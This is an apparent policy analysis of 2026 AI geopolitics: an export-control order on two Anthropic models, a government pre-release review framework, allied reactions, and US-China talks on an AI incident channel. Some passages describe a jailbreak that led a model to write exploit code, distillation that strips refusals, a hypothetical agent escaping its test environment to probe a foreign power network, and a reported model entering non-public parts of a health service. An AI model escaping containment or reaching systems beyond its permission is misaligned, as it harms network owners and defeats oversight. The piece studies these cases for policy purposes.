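CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, thinks coordinating allies is a sound idea but finds the coalition's membership criteria unclear and its commitments vague. It also doubts that an "America First" government will build an alliance that benefits all its members. Elcano is more suspicious of American motives. It argues that a divided Europe is easier for Washington to manage, and that Europe bargains badly because it has no common industrial policy for chips.

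Supporters reply that the members need one another. Japan has chemicals and optics, Australia has minerals, and the Netherlands has ASML. South Korea makes memory chips, and the Gulf states have capital. The United States has the chip designers and most of the customers. The European Commission expects new opportunities for European business. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, said cooperation would make her country more competitive.

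As supporters argue, no member could replace the whole supply chain alone, which gives each one a reason to stay that the safety declarations did not provide. This does not guarantee that members will share the gains equally. Australia, for example, might sell more minerals under Pax Silica and still need Washington's permission to buy chips.

In December 2025, Durante, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune (2025) that the group's growth would depend on concrete mechanisms, such as financing, standards or joint purchasing. By August, membership had more than tripled with no confirmed money from the fund. Governments evidently joined without waiting for the benefits, probably because signing required so little of them. For the same reason, the 25 signatures are weak evidence of what members would do if China threatened to stop buying their exports.

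Beijing objects to the coalition itself. On 16 November, a few days before the Shenzhen summit, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles or divide along ideological lines. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

The State Department had already answered the charge of exclusion at the launch, calling Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that was not about isolating others, LatestLY reported. That description is hard to accept completely, since the coalition exists largely to reduce dependence on China. But the Chinese newspaper's word "blockade" describes American export controls much better than it describes Pax Silica, which has not yet restricted any trade.

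### A founding member needs chip licences

Those export controls have affected a coalition member, Singapore. Four days after it signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department's remote-access rule again required licences to export advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries.

The UAE joined later than Singapore and has been treated very differently. At the June summit Helberg praised the UAE's courage and the value of its partnership with the United States, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for selected Emirati buyers. Membership of Pax Silica does not explain the difference, since both countries belong. The UAE gained more from its separate deal with Washington, and the investment that came with it, than Singapore did from joining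 early.

There may be good security reasons for the new licences, and the San Francisco signatories also wanted stronger enforcement of national controls. But Washington decided alone, through a department that does not run Pax Silica. Singapore's government can only comment afterwards, like any member of the public.

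## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two AI models

The US government has also withheld finished AI models from its partners. The Commerce Department first used export controls for this purpose on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The ban covered nationals of the closest US allies, including founding members of Pax Silica.

### From release to shutdown in three days

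On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

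The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed online.

| Date | What changed | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Some Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Export control order | Nobody | Nobody |
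| 26 June | Partial easing | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | The public, from 1 July | US organisations first, with foreign partners still under discussion |

The 26 June letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British company could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

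Four days later he lifted the licence requirement completely. SC Magazine UK linked Fable 5's return to a system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic did not mention one in its account. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners would get it.

### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something its competitors may do without one. The department can send these letters without consulting the public first. It had already sent them to chip companies about sales to China, but this was the first export control on specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

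The order also relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology to a French engineer on a temporary visa, US law treats this as an export to France, even if the technology never leaves the country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign under this rule.

This fits model weights fairly well, since an employee who handles the weights has the technology itself. But a customer in Paris gets only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release of the technology, for three reasons:

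- In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.
- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code.

Commerce could answer that rivals can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But according to the essay, this resembles reverse-engineering object code, which is not a release under the rules.

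In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a theory more favourable to the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote part of a tool for cyberattacks, its answer might therefore be controlled technology. The theory would cover dangerous answers but not a recipe or a translation. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

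The regulation Commerce cited is a poor fit for an order that covered a hospital in Canada, because it deals with military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was still in the regulations, although the Harvard essay assumes that the department could not use it because the Trump administration had rescinded it. That control covered only weights, so it would not have settled whether using a model is an export.

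Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

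### What Amazon's researchers found

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter of 12 June. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest early version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's account of what Sacks said, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5.

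Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no leading developer could release anything.

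Anthropic's account of 30 June, written after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, is more specific. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models. All of them could write the same demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

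Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but its claim is specific enough for the government to check. According to the company, researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, an emergency recall is hard to justify on the public evidence.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, which makes Fable 5 less useful to people who defend software. Whether officials gave Anthropic a fair chance to make this change before 12 June remains disputed.

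Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because officials also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, though with a request rather than the legal order Anthropic received.

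### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick named three conditions that the company had accepted:

- to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models
- to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to tell the government about any malicious activity

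He could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The second condition goes furthest because it covers models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's list of commitments gives some idea of what it involves. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside a significant amount of compute for government research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Some of this continued work it was already doing.

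The terms resemble the 2023 White House pledges to test models and share information about risks, but the government can now withdraw a product from foreign customers if it decides that Anthropic has fallen short. Anthropic promised this early access and reporting to the US government, and its list includes no equivalent for allied governments.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same thing. That conclusion favors Anthropic, which helped write the criteria. Still, such a scale would have given the company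 and the government specific criteria to argue over in June.

### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Under its framework, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The NSA decides which models qualify, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Officials and developers then choose "trusted partners" for early access.

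Just Security noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The final text also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models, as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Despite this disclaimer, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, its newest general-purpose model, to a small group of vetted organisations that month at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. The company had not planned to restrict the model. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the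 government picking the customers".

By then, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued that the framework was really a compulsory approval system. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also called the result licensing in practice. The argument is that a company has little choice about sharing its next model when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw one.

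The best evidence for this argument is Kessler's answer in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now know that his bureau can restrict who gets their models if they depart from the process in the executive order.

The review still differs legally from a licensing system, because a developer that skips it breaks no law and the government would have to justify each new restriction on the contested theory that using a model is an export. But in some ways developers are worse off than under an ordinary licensing system, which normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a British analysis, draws a similar contrast with the EU's AI Act, which gives European regulators access to models under published legal powers, whereas the American threshold is classified.

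The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders are therefore unsure what triggers a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* warns that if the trigger is the amount of compute used in training, a developer could make a model much more capable through later training that uses too little compute to reach the threshold.

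The framework added to the testing agreements that five companies already had with CAISI. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government to look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before the launch, but Commerce still acted three days after it. The agreements let government researchers examine a model, but evidently do not assure the company that the government will leave the model on the market. They can also help end a dispute, since CAISI was able to test the new safeguards within weeks.

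### What allies lost

In early June Anthropic had been expanding Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Hospitals, power companies, water suppliers and telecoms firms were among those using Mythos to look for flaws in their systems. British hospitals, companies and researchers also lost Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a member of parliament quoted in Nolan's Fortune article *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

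Accounts differ on what the European Union lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies the order cut off, but also reports that Anthropic had only been discussing access with it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic had made an offer after weeks of negotiation. The EU most likely lost an offer it had not yet been able to use, because the European Commission was still hoping to gain access on 1 July.

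Allied users got no warning, and no public account shows that Washington consulted their governments. Britain asked for an exemption. A source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any easing would more likely apply to all countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The first easing, however, covered only American organisations.

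That detail also weakens a more charitable reading. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington was probably trying to deal with an unsafe model, and that foreigners suffered because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This plausibly explains 12 June, when Americans lost the models too, but not 26 June, when Lutnick could have put a few allied cybersecurity agencies on his list and chose not to.

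Allied leaders reacted with varying degrees of anger. The Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France said he would not buy models from American companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

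On 15 June, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in France, several delegations discussed a possible solution with Lutnick. It would give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, diplomats told Reuters in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. RUSI found that the summit produced nothing conclusive. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, wanted trusted partners to help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

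None of the existing arrangements gave partners a right to such a role. Britain belonged to the testing network and was a founding member of Pax Silica, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Chatham House points out that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

The British institute later published findings about Mythos 5, but it did not fully regain access to Anthropic's models. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, although similar American organisations had access. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic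 had not explained the exclusion, and no public evidence shows that the US government asked for it. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so not every American developer was withholding access.

### Whether comparable models made the order pointless

Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order did little for security because similar abilities remained available elsewhere, especially in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that this made the restriction hard to sustain.

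The first claim is convincing for the jailbreak that prompted the order. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, then on the day Fable 5 went offline a foreign spy could have got the same results from several other models, including a Chinese one that the Commerce Department could not switch off.

It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Cody cites a British government test in which AI models tried to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, succeeded more often.

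That gap matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 22 attempts give 90%. A patient attacker might therefore succeed with the weaker model. But failed attempts on a real network can alert its defenders, and a success rate measured over ten attempts is only a rough estimate.

Cody also argues that governments can't contain models as they contain chips, because a model is a file that anyone can send across a border. That is true if the model's weights are public or stolen. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off users, as Anthropic did within hours.

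The second claim, that the order was lifted because other models were available, has little support. Lutnick said he lifted the controls because of Anthropic's safeguards and promises. He may have had other reasons, since more than 170 technology executives had signed a letter against the order, and allies, members of Congress and a litigant also objected. But if he had simply concluded that the restriction was useless, he would not have needed to restore access in stages or attach conditions.

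The order probably did little in 18 days to keep hacking skills from adversaries. It worked much better as pressure on a company. Commerce got a tighter filter, a say in the release of future models, and a precedent that Kessler could cite to other developers.

Comparable models gave foreign users only limited help. While the Commission waited for Mythos, it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work. This helped European defenders somewhat, but OpenAI is also an American company and had just restricted its newest model at the White House's request.

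## The United States and China

US allies had been using two American models, so Washington was able to cut off their access in June 2026. It has less access to withdraw from China, because the United States has restricted chip sales there since October 2022 and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially offers its models in the country. Still, an AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm both countries. American and Chinese officials have discussed that danger under both Biden and Trump, while their governments were in dispute over chips.

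### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry and said the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

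In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such commitment, while the United States had already made one with Britain and France.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision, not the information behind it. Early-warning software that mistakes a missile test for an attack could still mislead the person who decides. Neither government offered a way to check its systems, and states are very unlikely to show a rival their launch procedures. The promise also required very little change, since neither leader had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision.

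The commitment made in Lima had no visible effect on the conflict over chips. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### How the talks resumed

Reuters first reported new AI talks on 21 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead thought Beijing had become worried. In an interview reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), he said China had not realised how powerful its own openly published models were. He cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

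Each side therefore claimed that the other was the anxious one. Both accounts are self-serving, though they could both be true.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two officials also discussed uncontrolled AI agents and the danger that terrorists or criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

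China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had led the 2024 talks, but now the same negotiators were handling both tariffs and runaway AI. This gave AI senior attention and regular meetings, but it also meant that a trade dispute could interrupt the work on AI.

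### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are almost identical, with a few differences:

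| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

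The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use it in its own list, and a foreign ministry spokesperson was still saying "AI" two days later. The difference in names probably matters little, since US policy treats the two terms as equivalent. The lack of a definition for "incident" matters more. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House text does not explain what would count as one, and the Chinese text is no clearer.

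The Chinese list mentions neither chip controls nor the copying of American models, although Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned after the summit that the talks must not move towards the global governance of AI that he had rejected in New Delhi. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese spokesperson welcomed further talks but said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI.

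### What a working channel would need

Suppose an AI agent at a Californian company escapes its test environment and probes the network of a Chinese power company. Engineers in China see an intrusion from American servers. If they hear nothing from Washington, they may reasonably think the US government is attacking them. A quick message explaining that the intrusion is an accident and how to block the agent could prevent retaliation.

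Officials would first have to know when to send such a message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The September texts don't indicate whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an incident. A low threshold would require each government to keep reporting embarrassing accidents to its main rival, while a high one could delay the warning until after the damage.

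A phone line would also need someone willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. On the American side, Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, but it does not test AI models or run the country's cyber defences. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so an AI agent that reached a military network might fall under either the Treasury-led arrangement or the military one.

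How quickly a channel works depends on the companies as well as the governments. Under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, staff could take up to an hour to stop a suspicious training run. The company would then have to tell the government. California's AI law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agent can do a great deal in 24 hours, so a channel that waited for legally required reports would often be too slow.

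The hardest problem is secrecy. A useful alert would describe how the model behaves, which systems it has reached and what stops it. Those details could also show a rival how capable the model is, or which unpatched software flaws it has found. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said the countries could start by exchanging limited technical information without revealing sensitive details, but warned that distrust could hold them back.

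If a government says an incident was an accident but gives no details, it may not be believed, because a government that had launched a real cyberattack could say the same. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

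Nuclear accidents were in some ways an easier subject for Washington and Moscow than AI is for Washington and Beijing. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and both knew who owned the weapons. Nobody knows who has copies of openly published AI models. In the interview that Brown reported, Bessent said that Chinese models were perhaps 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that people could import them anywhere without safeguards. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded copy for an attack, officials in Beijing might know no more about it than officials in Washington.

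Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed most of these gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the talks who said time had been very short in September, so both sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article lists what they should settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control
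- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly
- what information the two sides share
- what follows if one side fails to report

The last item is the most ambitious, because neither government's September text sets any consequence for staying silent. The account also called for the talks to include more countries' views, which the US government would probably resist.

### No public sign of the November exchange

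On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that he expected to discuss how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge. China's public summary did not list either subject.

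A week later the governments had still not announced a date. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site 财新网, that the exchange was still due that month. No public record shows that it took place before the month ended.

Officials had chances to hold the promised exchange quietly when the new US-China trade council met on 13 November and when Trump and Xi spoke about AI in Shenzhen six days later. Counting the Shenzhen conversation as the exchange would be generous, because the September texts promised an exchange within a new dialogue, and there is no published account of the leaders settling any of the practical questions about incidents.

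The channel is in a similar state. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced it, Bessent was still saying he planned to propose a notification process. In November he said the countries were establishing the channel. No public evidence shows that either government has staffed, tested or used it. An emergency line between security officials could operate in secret, so one may exist anyway. But the two governments have published no threshold for using it, and developers in either country would need one to know what to report.

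Abiri calls the agreement a good first step but points out that reporting an incident helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Chinese companies have already pledged to assess their models before release, and American companies have accepted a voluntary government review, so the two sides would have existing commitments to compare.

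### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed "SI" and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

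"Guardrail" is not defined, so it could mean a test, a ban or a phone call between the two governments. The phrase expresses at most an agreement that some limits are desirable, and it comes from an interview with one leader.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

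This covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish might not qualify. A human can be "involved" by approving a plan that a machine wrote in seconds. In the Chinese account, judging by a 财新网 headline on the meeting, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control. That principle is wider and does not mention armed forces.

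Trump also told the summit that he would not allow strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for cooperation on safety. The two positions are partly compatible, since two governments can warn each other about accidents without regulating any company. But Bessent proposed discussing the assessment of models before release, which comes close to the regulation Trump said he would not allow. American negotiators would probably have to describe any such assessment as voluntary.

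### Four years of changing chip rules

While these talks started and stopped, the United States repeatedly changed which chips China could buy. Each time it tightened the limits, Nvidia responded with a weaker chip that complied with them.

| Date | US decision | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks the A100 and H100 | A800, later the H800, with slower links between chips |
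| October 2023 | Closes that gap | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Only weaker chips |
| July and August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow the H200, for 25% of the revenue | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | H200, with a licence |

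Within eight months in 2025, the Trump administration went from blocking the H20 chip to accepting the more powerful H200. The H20 scores 2,368 on the measure of processing performance that the Diffusion Rule used. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it scores 15,824, almost seven times as much. The policy reversal made American policy hard for Beijing to predict, but it also showed that Trump was willing to bargain over the rules.

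Permission to sell led to few sales. Chinese regulators had questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, as China tried to build its own chip industry. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. His claim fits Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output, but China has good reason to accept worse chips for a while if it expects another reversal.

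Chinese companies could meanwhile rent better chips abroad. The remote access rule aimed at this practice took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which released the text on 15 November, the rule treats remote access more like physical shipments. The Treasury had helped write the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's compute while leading the AI talks with China.

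The timing may have had little to do with Xi. Morrison Foerster points to worldwide attention on chip smuggling and an expectation that Congress would investigate. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies. On 24 November, 财新网 reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, one of them with links to Alibaba.

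China did not cancel the summit over any of this. On 16 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the San Francisco Declaration would affect the meeting. The spokesperson's only comment on the summit was that the two sides were staying in touch (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

### The dispute over distillation

Chip restrictions help the United States less if Chinese developers can learn from American models instead. On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

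A developer that trains its model on a stronger American model's answers gets worked examples of good reasoning or code, though not the stronger model's weights. It would otherwise have to produce those examples by expensive trial and error. The developer still needs chips for its own training, but part of the computation has already been done on the American company's servers.

Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. According to a Reuters report in November, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

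Outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because nobody can compare the Chinese models with versions trained without the outputs of American models. Each side also has a reason to favor its own answer. If distillation explains most of the progress, the chip controls look more effective than the quality of Chinese models suggests, and Chinese engineers deserve less of the credit.

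Distillation can also weaken safety, because a developer can keep the answers that teach a skill and leave out the refusals. The new model may then learn to find software flaws without learning when to decline. Anthropic and OpenAI can try to detect and block the accounts used for distillation, but this can only limit future copying. The incident channel does not cover distillation unless one side calls it an incident when done at large scale, which the other would certainly reject.

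### Do chip controls help or hurt the talks?

Critics of the controls can point to the Geneva meeting on AI risk, which the Chinese delegation used partly to complain about the controls. A government that thinks the United States wants to hold it back will suspect that American warnings about safety have the same purpose. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If they are right, the controls are gradually reducing the leverage they give the United States.

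Export controls also discourage disclosure. If a Chinese company lost control of a model it had trained on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Beijing might have to reveal where the chips were and who rented them to report the accident properly. The Commerce Department could use that information to cut off the supplier, so the company would be safer keeping quiet. American officials face a milder version of this problem, since an honest report about an escaped model would reveal to China how advanced the model was.

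Supporters of the controls argue that a country short of compute has a reason to keep talking to the one that can supply it. This is less persuasive because, as Stanciuc reported, the two sides left export controls out of their AI talks. China has won concessions on export controls, such as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, through trade bargaining, where it could threaten to withhold rare earths. It has no evident reason to expect chips in return for reporting AI accidents.

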